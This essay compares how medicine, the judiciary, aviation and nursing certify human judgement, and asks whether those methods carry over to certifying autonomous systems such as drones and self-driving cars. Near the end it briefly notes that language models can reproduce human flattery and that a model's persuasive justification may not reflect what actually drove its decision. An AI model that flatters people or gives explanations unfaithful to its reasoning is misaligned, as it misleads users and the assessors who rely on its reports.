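# How professions certify judgement in doctors, judges, pilots and nurses, and what follows for certifying machines

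## What a professional licence is and how the four professions grant it

A professional licence is a revocable permission for a named person to do work that the law forbids others to do. Doctors, pilots and nurses hold licences. Judges are instead appointed to an office, which similarly gives a named person powers that ordinary citizens lack.

Doctors, judges, pilots and nurses all face situations that no rulebook settles. A patient may have two illnesses whose treatments conflict, or a storm may close the planned airport when fuel is already low. The professional then needs judgement, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and decide well when no rule applies, or when rules conflict or should be set aside. Before anyone may act alone, an institution has to conclude that they have enough of it. Makers and regulators now face the same problem with autonomous systems, machines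 that make and carry out decisions without a person approving each one.

### What a licence does

The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the UK. Its licence allows a doctor to prescribe medicines and treat patients, according to the GMC's *The licence to practise*. The licence is separate from the doctor's place on the medical register. Some doctors without a licence stay on the register to show that they are in good standing, but they should not practise. The register entry shows patients whether a doctor has a licence. A doctor who falsely suggests that they hold one breaks the law, according to *GMC registration from overseas*, a guide from the MDU, which defends doctors in legal disputes.

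Every licence has a scope of practice, which is the set of tasks, people and conditions it covers. A new medical graduate's scope is narrow. Provisional registration permits work only in an approved first-year training post, according to the GMC's *Types of registration*.

Keeping a licence also depends on passing later checks. The GMC's *What is revalidation?* sets out the cycle for doctors, who have an appraisal every year. Every five years a "responsible officer", usually a senior doctor in the same organisation, reports on whether the doctor is keeping up to date and giving good care. The GMC then decides whether the doctor keeps the licence. A doctor can lose it without having harmed anyone. The GMC's *Deciding whether to withdraw a licence* directs officials to check whether the doctor had the appraisals and gathered the evidence for them, and to consider whether withdrawal would be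 proportionate.

### Licensing a person and certifying a product

Product certification is an official finding that a device meets a specification within stated operating conditions. Aviation authorities both certify products and license people. An aircraft's type certificate covers a design, and so every aircraft the factory builds to that design, whereas a pilot's certificate covers one person.

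The American rule on pilots' flying tests links the certification of the aircraft to the licensing of the pilot (section 61.43 of title 14 of the federal regulations, *Practical tests*, in the eCFR). If the aircraft's type certification data sheet specifies a single pilot, the applicant must show that they can fly it alone. If the aircraft's documents allow either one pilot or two, the applicant may bring a copilot to the test, but the pilot's certificate then carries the limitation "Second in Command Required" until the applicant passes alone.

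The evidence differs too. An engineer can specify in advance the load a wing must bear, then load a wing until it breaks. Nobody can specify the right decision in an unforeseen emergency, so a licensing authority samples what a person does and infers the rest. A manufacturer that alters a certified design has to go back to the regulator, whereas a pilot changes with every flight, as the regulator hopes. Responsibility also differs, because a licensed person who decides badly can lose the right to work.

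### The four routes to acting alone

The table gives the usual route in one jurisdiction for each profession. The pilot's column describes the American private certificate, the first certificate that lets a pilot carry passengers in an aeroplane of any size the rating covers.

| | Doctor (UK) | Judge (England and Wales) | Pilot (US, private) | Nurse (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Medical degree | Legal qualification and five or seven years' legal experience | Age 17 and medical fitness | Approved nursing degree |
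| Examinations | Medical Licensing Assessment: a knowledge test and a clinical skills test | Online tests, then interview | Written knowledge test and practical test | University's own assessments; no single national examination for UK-trained nurses |
| Supervised period | 12 months in a first-year post | None in general; some salaried posts require earlier sitting days | Usually at least 40 flight hours, half of them with an instructor | Placements during the degree, about half the course |
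| Character check | No unresolved fitness-to-practise issue | "Good character", by statute | None at this level; airline captains need "good moral character" | Declaration of good character, which the university supports |
| Who signs | Training directors and a dean; then the GMC | Judicial Appointments Commission recommends | Instructor endorses; examiner passes | Practice and academic assessors; then the Nursing and Midwifery Council |
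| Scope | Unsupervised practice, at first only in approved settings | The court or tribunal of the appointment | Stated classes of aircraft; no flying for hire | A field such as adult or children's nursing |
| Renewal | Yearly appraisal; decision every five years | None for salaried judges before retirement at 75 | No expiry, but a flight review every two years | Every three years |

The MDDUS's *Now you're a doctor... almost*, from another doctors' defence body, traces the doctor's supervised year to the Goodenough report of 1944. The report recommended that no doctor practise independently without such a year, and Parliament acted on this in the Medical Act 1950. Graduates now start the year having passed a two-part licensing assessment, described in the Medical Schools Council's *Medical Licensing Assessment*, but they still may not work unsupervised. First a training programme director,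 a foundation school director and a dean, or people who sign for them, must be satisfied that the doctor has reached the required outcomes. The doctor must also serve the time, since the GMC rejects a certificate signed 28 days or more before the year's end, according to the UK Foundation Programme's *Timeline for F1 completion*. Even after full registration, the new doctor must stay in an approved practice setting until the first five-yearly check, under the GMC's *What is full registration?*.

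Judges in England and Wales have no equivalent year. According to the Judicial Appointments Commission's *Check you're eligible*, candidates need seven years of legal experience for the circuit bench and above, and five for most other legal posts. A year counts if the candidate spent at least a fifth of it on law-related activity, which can include teaching law or drafting documents. Courtroom experience may help but is not necessary. The *Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007* reduced the requirements from ten and seven years to seven and five, according to its notes. Some salaried posts also require prior service as a judge, usually 30 completed sitting days, often in a part-time role. The nearest thing to a trial period is therefore work as a judge, with real power over litigants.

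A pilot's route to a licence ends with a single practical test. *Practical test*, a glossary entry from the flight school Angle of Attack, reprints the federal definition, under which the applicant answers questions and demonstrates manoeuvres in flight, in a simulator or in a training device. An applicant who fails one area of operation fails the whole test. The examiner may be a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspector or a designee the agency has authorised, and an FAA order gives both of them procedures for issuing a temporary certificate.

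Britain and the United States license nurses very differently. A British-trained nurse qualifies through the university and the assessors who watched the placements. American state boards require nurses to pass a national computer-based exam, the NCLEX-RN, and generally require no supervised period between passing it and full practice.

### Judges with little or no examination

Most criminal cases in England and Wales go to a magistrates' court, where unpaid, part-time volunteers called lay magistrates often decide them. The government's guide *Become a magistrate* requires applicants to be aged between 18 and 74 and to have good character and certain personal qualities, but not legal training or formal qualifications.

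The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Selection process for magistrates* (2026) sets out the selection rules of April 2026. An applicant to the criminal court should first make at least two visits to watch magistrates at work. The applicant then takes an online test of 20 questions, which is untimed but must be completed within a ten-day window. In sample items from the Judiciary's *Magistrate recruitment qualifying assessment*, the applicant ranks four responses to a scenario and is not expected to have prior knowledge. Those who pass have an interview of about 75 minutes, normally by video call, and must score 3 or above on each of five attributes. The recommendation depends only on the interview score. Every applicant names two referees, but officials need not contact them.

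Magistrates train for four days before their first sitting and for about ten days in total over two years, according to the Somerset Lieutenancy, the office of the monarch's representative in that county. Such short training is tolerable because magistrates decide together with colleagues, a legal adviser helps them with the law, and a mentor supports them through the first year. The system relies on that arrangement at least as much as on the individual, and ministers want more from it. In *Thousands of new magistrates wanted in 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Justice aimed to add some 2,000 magistrates in a single financial year, and in October it announced in *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) that magistrates would gain the power to pass longer sentences. Yet when someone who has sat as a magistrate for a decade applies for a professional judgeship, the Judicial Appointments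 Commission counts that service as neither legal nor judicial experience.

In much of the United States, voters elect judges. Above the Law's *Stats of the Week* (2025) counted 21 states that hold popular elections for their supreme courts and 11 more that elect only lower-court judges. Candidates for the highest courts are almost always lawyers, but many candidates for lower courts are not. Greene and Renberg (2022), in *Judging Without a J.D.*, surveyed every state and found that 32 allow at least some low-level judges to sit without a law degree. In 17 states, such judges may decide evictions.

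These posts are usually filled by election, and ABA Journal's *Judges without JDs* describes several. Texas has about 800 elected justices of the peace, more than 90% of them without law degrees. They must complete 80 hours of classes by the end of their first year, but only about 26 of those hours before they take the bench. West Virginia's constitution forbids the state to require that magistrates be lawyers, and seven of its 169 magistrates are. Route Fifty reported in 2017 that Montana required 1,500 hours of preparation for a barber but only a four-day course for an elected justice of the peace, who could jail a defendant for up to six months.

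The main American safeguard when a judge is not a lawyer is a new trial before one who is. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed non-lawyer judges to sentence defendants to jail as long as the defendants could have such a trial, according to the Sixth Amendment Center's *Should non-lawyer judges be sending people to jail?* Route Fifty found that 14 of the 22 states where non-lawyers could hear misdemeanour cases gave jailed defendants that right.

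A law degree is the main formal difference between these judges and those who are lawyers, but Greene told the ABA Journal that nobody has enough evidence to know whether it alters the outcome of a case. In New York, non-lawyers make up roughly 60% of town and village justices but account for 123 of the 137 whom the state has removed since 1978. These figures don't show whether non-lawyers decide cases worse, because removal punishes misconduct, and a judge can behave well but rule badly, or the reverse. The share of non-lawyers on the bench may also have changed since 1978.

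### Where the rules name judgement

All four professions depend on judgement, but their entry rules seldom mention it. The clearest mention is in the American rule for pilots' tests, section 61.43, which requires applicants to perform the listed tasks, show mastery of the aircraft, show proficiency "within the approved standards", and pass the test by "demonstrating sound judgment". The first three requirements refer to published tasks or standards, but the rule gives no definition or pass mark for the fourth. The FAA's published standards for each task include risks that the applicant must recognise and manage, which gives examiners some basis for assessing judgement, but the rule does not specify how well an applicant must handle those risks to demonstrate it.

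In 2008, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Practical tests* already required sound judgement. It defined mastery by an outcome "never seriously in doubt", which also depended on the examiner's impression. The FAA has since tied mastery to successful performance of the required tasks, but has made no similar change for judgement.

Other authorities mention judgement in passing or use a related term. The English statute on *Judicial appointments and discipline* (2010) requires selectors to choose judges "solely on merit" and only if they are of good character, but does not define merit there. The South African Judicial Service Commission's *Summary and Explanation of the Criteria and Guidelines* includes "good judgement" under being appropriately qualified, alongside track record and experience in practice. The GMC's *Medical Licensing Assessment* has "managing uncertainty" as one of its three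 themes. For magistrates, the Somerset Lieutenancy lists "sound judgement" among the qualities candidates need. The five attributes in the 2026 selection rules include making "fair, impartial and transparent decisions" but do not use the word "judgement".

Some of these authorities test judgement directly, with an examination that presents cases and scores the candidate's decisions. The Judicial Appointments Commission typically uses 20 situational judgement questions in its qualifying test, and the magistrates' online test is similar. But passing only admits the candidate to the next stage. Under the rules for magistrates, the online test is used only to choose whom to interview, and a doctor who has passed every examination must still work for a year under supervision. In deciding whether to let someone act alone, the institutions rely mainly on indirect evidence of judgement: years in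 the profession, a senior colleague's signature, a clean record and sometimes a majority vote.

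## What judgement is and why knowing the rules does not show it

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), the philosopher Immanuel Kant observed that a physician, judge or statesman can know many fine rules well enough to teach them and still stumble in applying them. Some understand a rule in general but cannot tell whether a particular case falls under it. Others have had too little practice with real cases. Kant was writing about logic rather than licensing, but his observation is a reason not to rely on a candidate's knowledge of the rules alone.

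The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* quotes Kant's definition of judgement as the capacity to tell whether something falls under a given rule. Professional judgement is broader, because it also covers cases that no rule settles. It includes noticing which features of a situation change what ought to be done.

### Kant's regress

Kant argued that no rulebook can supply judgement, because a rule for applying rules would itself need applying. Suppose a hospital forbids giving penicillin to anyone allergic to it. A patient says penicillin once made her ill, so the doctor must decide whether she is allergic. The hospital could add a rule that an itchy rash counts as a sign of allergy and an upset stomach does not. But the patient remembers blotches that appeared a week later, when she also had a virus. Another rule could cover late rashes during viral infections,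 but the doctor would still have to decide whether this was one. Every added rule is general, so somebody must still decide whether it fits this patient. At some point, somebody has to see how a rule applies without consulting another rule.

Knowing the rules is therefore not enough for judgement, and an examination in which candidates only state them cannot show that they have it. Kant also held that people can practise judgement but cannot be taught it, and he called the lack of it stupidity, for which he knew no remedy. The regress supports only the weaker claim that rules alone cannot teach judgement.

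It also leaves open whether anyone can test judgement. An examiner can present cases and see how the candidate handles them. Kant must have thought that observers could recognise judgement, since he complained about learned people who lacked it. But the regress applies to examiners too. They cannot write a marking scheme that covers every good answer, so they need judgement to mark.

The regress also does not show that machines cannot have judgement. It defeats anyone who must consult a rule before every step. People avoid it by responding to some cases directly, and computers avoid it too. A processor carries out an instruction without looking up another instruction on how to do so. A neural network trained on thousands of photographs of rashes will classify a new one without anyone having written it a rule for rashes. It may classify badly, but as with a medical student, the way to find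 out is to test it on cases.

### Practical wisdom and experience

Aristotle thought experience supplies what general knowledge leaves out. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) summarises his three forms of knowledge: *episteme* is universal scientific knowledge, *techne* is the craft of making things, and *phronesis* is practical wisdom about how to act in particular circumstances. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest but not which meats are light.

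Aristotle also noticed that the young can excel at geometry but generally lack practical wisdom, or phronesis. In *A Plea for Judgment*, the philosopher Michael Davis (2011) uses this remark to distinguish phronesis, which covers the whole of life, from the judgement that belongs to a discipline. A person can judge well in politics and badly at home. A licensing body needs evidence only of judgement in the licensed work.

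In 1980 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, proposed a model of how experience changes skill. In the version that became standard, a novice follows rules that ignore context, and an advanced beginner starts to notice things the rules left out. A competent performer chooses a goal and plans for it. A proficient one sees the situation as a whole but still has to work out what to do, while an expert usually sees what to do as well. Patricia Benner applied the model to nursing in *From Novice to Expert* (1984), drawing on nurses' accounts of their own work. *In praise of professional judgment*, by Leary and Maxwell, uses it to defend nurses' expertise. In their summary, an expert draws on typical and atypical cases to recognise when a situation needs something unusual.

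Nurses in neonatal intensive care offer some of the best evidence that this ability is real. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research on nurses who could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. The researchers took them through specific incidents and found a range of cues, some new to the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on rules for adults would have misread them. One of the researchers and a new colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and built a course for new nurses. So some of what looks like Kant's unteachable talent is knowledge that nobody has yet written down.

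### Judgement and its neighbours

Knowledge is the easiest quality to distinguish from judgement. Davis compares a person who knows what engineers know but lacks engineering judgement to a reference book. Skill is closer to judgement, but a highly skilled surgeon can still operate on a patient who would have been better off without surgery. Intelligence helps people solve a problem once they have framed it, while judgement partly consists of noticing which problem they have. Davis also distinguishes judgement from decisiveness, which a computer could be given by programming it to pick the second option whenever its other criteria fail.

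Good character is harder to separate from judgement. An honest and kind nurse can miss an obvious danger, so character does not guarantee judgement. But no licensing body could accept that a swindler who reads people brilliantly "decides well". Davis argues that good judgement in a profession includes the profession's ethics, and that most virtues need judgement in turn, since courage without it is foolhardiness. Downie and Macnaughton (2009), in *In defence of professional judgement*, say that a doctor's attitude to the patient should help inform medical judgement and is much harder to develop than technical knowledge.

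Davis thinks the best available definition of judgement comes from the philosopher Harold Brown, who described it as the ability to assess a situation and its evidence and reach a reasonable decision without following rules. Davis objects that this describes the process only by what it lacks, and that it leaves out the disposition to use the ability. The first objection applies equally to defining judgement as deciding well where the rules don't settle the decision. A regulator can accept that flaw, because it has to recognise good decisions rather than explain how people reach them. The second objection matters more for licensing, because a candidate may judge well in an examination and carelessly on a night shift.

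### Four hard cases

Smoke appears in an airliner's cabin soon after take-off, while the aircraft is still carrying too much fuel to land within its weight limit. American regulations let the pilot in command depart from the operating rules as far as an emergency requires. But a faint burning smell may come from a failing wire or a galley oven, and the pilot cannot tell which from the regulation. So the pilot needs judgement even to apply the rule that permits breaking other rules.

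A nurse checks an order for gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The patient, drug, dose, route and time are all correct, so the order passes the standard check. But the patient has passed hardly any urine since the morning, so the nurse should question the order before giving the drug. Questioning every order would delay treatment for everyone, so judgement also includes recognising when a case is ordinary.

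Hospitals do not always act on nurses' judgement. British hospitals use early warning scores, which combine a patient's vital signs into a number, and staff call a doctor when that number reaches a set threshold. Leary and Maxwell cite research in which junior doctors refused early referrals based on nurses' judgement because the score had not reached the threshold. The same research found more false alarms when hospitals delegated the vital signs checks to healthcare assistants and nurses' judgement no longer complemented the score.

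A doctor may need judgement even when no rule has to be broken. Downie and Macnaughton ask what a psychiatrist should do when the evidence suggests that a treatment will improve 65% of patients. The figure describes a group, but the psychiatrist has to decide about one person, who may be too confused or hostile to help. A rule based on that figure cannot settle the decision, because it does not establish whether this patient differs from the others in a way that matters.

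New York's highest court faced the judge's version in 1889, in *Riggs v. Palmer*. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The majority refused him the inheritance, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own crime. Two judges dissented because they thought the statute was clear and the criminal law had already punished him. Neither side was incompetent, and Davis allows that two equally skilled practitioners can reach different judgements without either making a mistake. Deciding well in a case like this means reaching a defensible answer for reasons that bear on the case, which is harder to score than finding a single right answer.

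### How outsiders recognise judgement

Davis points out that anyone can check a chess player's or weather forecaster's record, but few patients can check a doctor's reasoning. He thinks the public solves this by first deciding which disciplines produce reliable results, then letting each trusted discipline identify its competent members through degrees, examinations, licences and references. People also look at biography. An engineer's opinion of a bridge carries more weight if she has crawled among its girders, because she is more likely to have taken account of everything relevant.

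This fits the routes into medicine and nursing well, since both require a series of sign-offs from senior practitioners. It also shows how much depends on the people who sign. Licensing is formally a government function, but Davis notes that members of the discipline typically write the examination questions and dominate the disciplinary boards. If they share a mistaken idea of good practice, they will pass it on to the people they license.

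ABET, which accredits engineering degrees, has required graduates to be able to use engineering judgement since the 2019–20 cycle, but Francis and colleagues found that teachers and practitioners still had few usable frameworks for developing or assessing it.

### When experience deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite experiences of expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually considered a single plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

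Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that it deserves trust only when the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had a proper chance to learn them, through practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide, because people cannot tell from the inside whether a hunch comes from skill. One of their examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself, and each new case wrongly confirmed his skill. The Dreyfus model describes how experts come to see situations, but it gives no way to rule out an expert like this one.

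A broader challenge to professional judgement is that simple formulas often predict outcomes at least as well. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between statistical predictions and people's forecasts, mostly those of clinical psychologists. The formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison, although they used only part of the information the forecasters had. Kahneman and Klein also report a later review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 of them and clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

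In a 1970 experiment, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models used no information that the clinicians lacked. They did better because they were consistent, whereas people often give different answers to the same case on different days.

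These results are damaging, but they cover a particular kind of task. Kahneman and Klein note that the formulas were often wrong too, and that they beat people mainly where the cues are weak. Building a formula requires a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and conditions that will not change much. The psychiatrist's question about the 65% comes close to meeting those requirements, and a good formula might well answer it better than the psychiatrist. Deciding how to respond to smoke in the cabin does not meet them. A formula also will not usually show that a case is unlike those it was built from, and Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise such an anomaly as a mark of real expertise. Professionals can still claim expertise in these kinds of case, although the range is smaller than many of them suppose.

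Experience also seems to improve judgement more in some professions than in others. In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein discuss, James Shanteau found expertise among test pilots and poor performance among experienced court judges. Nurses and physicians were good at some of their tasks and weak at others. These findings fit the feedback that each group gets. A pilot learns within seconds that a landing was bad, whereas a judge who refuses bail never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Appeals correct errors of law but seldom supply that information. The five or seven years of legal experience that England and Wales require of judges may therefore be good evidence of legal knowledge but much weaker evidence of judgement about people.

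### Reckoning and judgement

The most developed argument that computers lack judgement comes from Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, who published *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. In a talk that year, *Reckoning and Judgment*, he used "reckoning" to mean the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and he included modern deep learning in it. The University of Toronto's summary of the book describes judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action.

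Smith gives his reasons in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. If his coffee cup seemed to leap into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk, rather than believe it, because he requires his picture of the world to fit how the world really is. He thinks a system can do this only if it has something at stake and cares about the truth. People entrust childcare to adults for a similar reason. No list of instructions can include everything that matters, so a child left in charge might protest after a disaster, "But I did everything you said!"

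An examiner could use misleading cases to test the first requirement, noticing that one's picture of a situation is wrong, because it shows up in decisions. The second requirement, caring, might not show up in any single decision. Smith's argument depends on the claim that noticing is impossible without caring. If he is right, machines that care about nothing should keep failing such cases, and examiners should be able to identify them. If a machine kept passing, then either it cares or caring is not necessary for deciding well.

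The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023) also replied to *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, she calls Smith's conception highly idealised. She argues that it may be a fair standard for intelligence, but that its implications for when to deploy AI are less clear than he suggests. Someone still has to decide which tasks need judgement and which need only reckoning, and Pamuk looks to political philosophy rather than metaphysics to help make that decision. Her point is relevant to licensing because many competent doctors would fall short of Smith's ideal at the end of a long shift.

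Davis had reached a conclusion like Smith's with a different argument. He argued that no program could have judgement as long as programs consist entirely of algorithms, although some programs could substitute for judgement. His example was chess, which computers won by massive calculation while people recognised patterns. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play blitz chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Davis's argument would still exclude the network because it is an algorithm, but the exclusion now depends on how he defines judgement rather than on how the program chooses its moves.

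*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a newer version of the objection about language models, arguing that a model's "judgement" is only a set of probabilities for the next piece of text, with no values or stakes behind it. This may be a fair account of the mechanism, but it would be equally true of a model that handled every hard case well and one that handled them all badly, so it cannot help a regulator tell them apart.

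*Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026) defines artificial wisdom by behaviour, as reliable, context-sensitive regulation of decisions. It examines whether a model keeps or revises its decisions appropriately as conditions change. It does not infer consciousness or moral personhood from a good result. It also warns that a persuasive justification may not reflect what drove a decision, so a right answer does not show that the model reached it for the right reasons.

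A regulator that adopted Smith's full standard would need evidence that the candidate cares what happens. The four professions mostly assume this of human candidates.

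## The argument from human licences to machine certificates, and what it takes for granted

The case for certifying machines by the methods that professions use on people has four premises.

1. Professional checks mostly admit people whose judgement deserves trust.
2. Much of the evidence behind those checks is indirect, such as hours served or a senior colleague's signature.
3. That evidence is informative because of certain facts about the candidates, for example that people learn from practice and usually want to live.
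4. Those facts also hold of the machine, or somebody can show that they do.

The claim about indirect evidence is easy to support. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, calls the qualification of military pilots "largely a trust process". A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot to decide well in abnormal conditions. It is harder to establish that the checks mostly admit the right people, because nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have performed. Most of the dispute about machines concerns the last two premises.

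People draw three different conclusions from the comparison. The most ambitious is that authorities can certify machines with the practices they use for people. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. Mcity, a vehicle test centre at the University of Michigan, has already designed a two-part driver's test for self-driving cars, according to The Hill. One part has about 50 tests of basic competence, and the other presents especially dangerous situations. The argument for using the same practices needs all four premises. The added trust may also be unwarranted, since a familiar exam could reassure the public about a machine for which a pass means very little.

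A more modest conclusion is that human licensing serves only as a source of requirements. An engineer can use the rules for a pilot's licence as a list of things worth checking, then look for a suitable way to check each one in software. This can work even if flight hours are no evidence of a machine's ability, because the engineer uses the profession's requirements without relying on the evidence it accepts from people.

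Sceptics conclude that the practices do not carry over. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, reported on a series of American workshops and called for a major rethink instead of trying to reuse existing practices. They found it unclear even which specifications an authority should use to certify autonomous systems. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, looked outside the professions and proposed staged approval like that for new drugs.

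The right conclusion may depend on the kind of evidence. An examiner can learn something about a student pilot from forty hours of flying because people improve with practice and carry what they learn into new conditions. Fortune (2015) reported that researchers argued driverless cars were different. A teenager who practises in good weather gets better at driving in bad weather, but a driverless car improved only when its manufacturer sent new software. According to the article, machine learning could change this. Developers now train driving systems on recorded journeys, but if the software stays fixed between updates, a thousand hours on the road can be used to estimate how often the car fails but don't show that it has learned anything.

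### Where the comparison came from

Engineers and philosophers who met at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, set out an early version of this argument in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017). They observe that society licenses or certifies anything that can harm people, from surgeons to chainsaws. Certifying a tool relies on somebody taking proper care of it. An autonomous system has nobody directly in control to take that care, so the group asks how anyone could make sure that it meets the relevant criteria.

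The group also saw why the professions might not supply the answer. Moral theories assume that whoever applies them is human and already shares certain common-sense agreements about good and bad. The group's example is a puzzle called Cake or Death, in which an artificial agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. Philosophers have no interest in that dilemma because no human being faces it, but an engineer has to make sure that the machine doesn't face it either.

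Motives are different too. Charisi and colleagues think that people behave well mainly for reasons of their own, though punishments and incentives help, whereas a machine's motive always traces back to its design. People also share more or less the same "hardware", while engineers can build machines in many different ways. This matters a great deal for licensing, because an examiner who has met a thousand student pilots can guess a lot about the next one, but two autonomous systems that do the same job may have almost nothing else in common, so experience with one is a poor guide to the other.

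### Fisher and colleagues' process

Michael Fisher, a computer scientist who belonged to that group, later helped to turn the comparison into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that regulators write rules for people, assuming that a trained pilot or driver will behave professionally without spelling out what that involves. When software takes over the job, somebody has to spell it out, and if people need a licence for that job, the licence is a good place to start.

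They divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer handles low-level control, such as an autopilot keeping an aircraft steady. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer takes over in situations that the rules don't cover, or in which the system may have to break them. Their example is airmanship, the pilot's term for good judgement in flying. A car that finds an obstacle in its lane can follow the rules until it has to consider driving on the wrong side of the road, at which point it needs the principles layer.

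The process covers four areas: what the human licence assesses, what it assumes about people without assessment, what the law requires and when departing from it is justified, and how the controls assume a human operator.

For licensing, the engineer takes each quality that the profession checks and finds a way to test it in software. Simulation can replace a check of physical skill, such as the fine adjustments needed to land an aircraft. Software could memorise the answers to a written exam, so the assessor tests knowledge through scenarios in which the system has to apply that knowledge.

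The licence may also test whether a candidate understands which rules matter most. The paper's best-known example is a drone that is about to crash. It can either stay inside its geofence, the electronic boundary it must not cross, and come down on a populated area, or cross the boundary into an unpopulated one. A competent human operator tells air traffic control that the drone is going to violate the geofence, and then lets it. If the software reasons explicitly about such priorities, engineers can verify that reasoning mathematically. Otherwise, they have to put the system in situations like this and see what it does.

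Fisher and colleagues ask when a system should override a legal rule, how it would recognise the occasion and how it would decide what to do instead. Designers can answer part of this by ranking bad outcomes. A drone that must hit either a heap of rubbish or the car parked beside it should hit the rubbish, and harm to a person should rank as worse than any damage to property. But the ranking is not always this obvious. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not let a driver exceed the speed limit even to save a life, on the argument that nobody may endanger one person to rescue another.

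The controls, including the cockpit, are designed for a pilot who has hands, reacts at human speed and needs a moment to take in the situation before taking over. Engineers can keep these controls, replace them or add new ones for the software, but they also have to ask what the controls leave to common sense. A human pilot will notice if a wing comes off, so no rule requires the operator to keep checking that the aircraft has two. Software might register only the instability and keep choosing manoeuvres that need both wings. A human crew faced a similar problem when an engine explosion set off many apparently unrelated alerts, but the pilot worked out the cause and landed safely.

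Licensing also assumes that everyone has certain qualities. The paper's list includes basic knowledge, such as the fact that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and senses, which let a pilot hear or feel that something is wrong with an aircraft. It also includes enough experience of life to recognise a sound as bad without having heard it before, and values. Nobody asks pilots to prove that they will not crash on purpose, or operators that they will never choose to hurt others.

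Leaving such things unsaid is dangerous with software. No one has to tell a human air traffic controller to keep traffic moving, but a system required only to prevent collisions could meet that requirement by grounding every aircraft. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator also state how much traffic the system must handle.

This process convincingly supports the modest conclusion that human licences are a source of requirements. It also shows how a narrow scope reduces the work, because nobody has to show that an autopilot used only at cruising altitude can land. But the process has two weaknesses. First, mathematical verification works best on explicit reasoning, and the most capable systems of 2026 learn their behaviour from data and store it in billions of numerical weights, so their assessors mostly have to rely on scenarios instead. Second, once someone has written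 down the geofence case, it becomes one more rule. Airmanship is for the cases that nobody has written down, so a system could pass every scenario on the list and still lack it.

The paper suggests that assessors of software can ignore personality traits such as aggression or an ego too big to accept criticism. This was reasonable for the software of 2020, but it is also now dated. A language model trained on human writing can reproduce human failings, including flattery, so an assessor today would have to check for them.

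### What a birth certificate proves

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued in 2015 that self-driving cars should take a licensing test. They said that most such tests for people evaluate eyesight, knowledge of the rules and driving skill (Degroat, 2015, *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*). Philip Koopman, a software safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this kind of list omits the birth certificate that candidates must also produce. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020), he describes this as the part of the test where they prove that they are human.

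Being a 16-year-old human suggests that a driver can cope with ambiguity, think about consequences and take more care when a situation becomes unpredictable. It also suggests that the driver will usually find something reasonable to do when something bizarre happens. In an earlier essay, Koopman imagined a 12-year-old who handles a car brilliantly and knows all the traffic rules. He knew of no American state that would give that child even a learner's permit.

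Age is a crude measure of maturity, as he admits. It works as well as it does because a 16-year-old has spent years crossing roads, riding in cars and finding out that falling over hurts. The driving test can be short because the examiner can assume all of that experience. When a machine takes the same test, the examiner can assume almost nothing beyond the manoeuvres it performs, so its pass is weaker evidence of competence, even if it drives better on the day.

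The Maryland thesis describes a failure of the kind that Koopman worries about. It analyses flight tests of an autonomous system doing a task that the US Navy reserves for qualified pilots. The system completed the task under controlled conditions but failed in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. This was a single system, and better ones may cope, but no amount of success in the controlled conditions would have revealed the problem. Fortune (2024) reported that Henry Liu, who directs Mcity and favours a driver's test for machines, has conceded that no test could prevent every crash.

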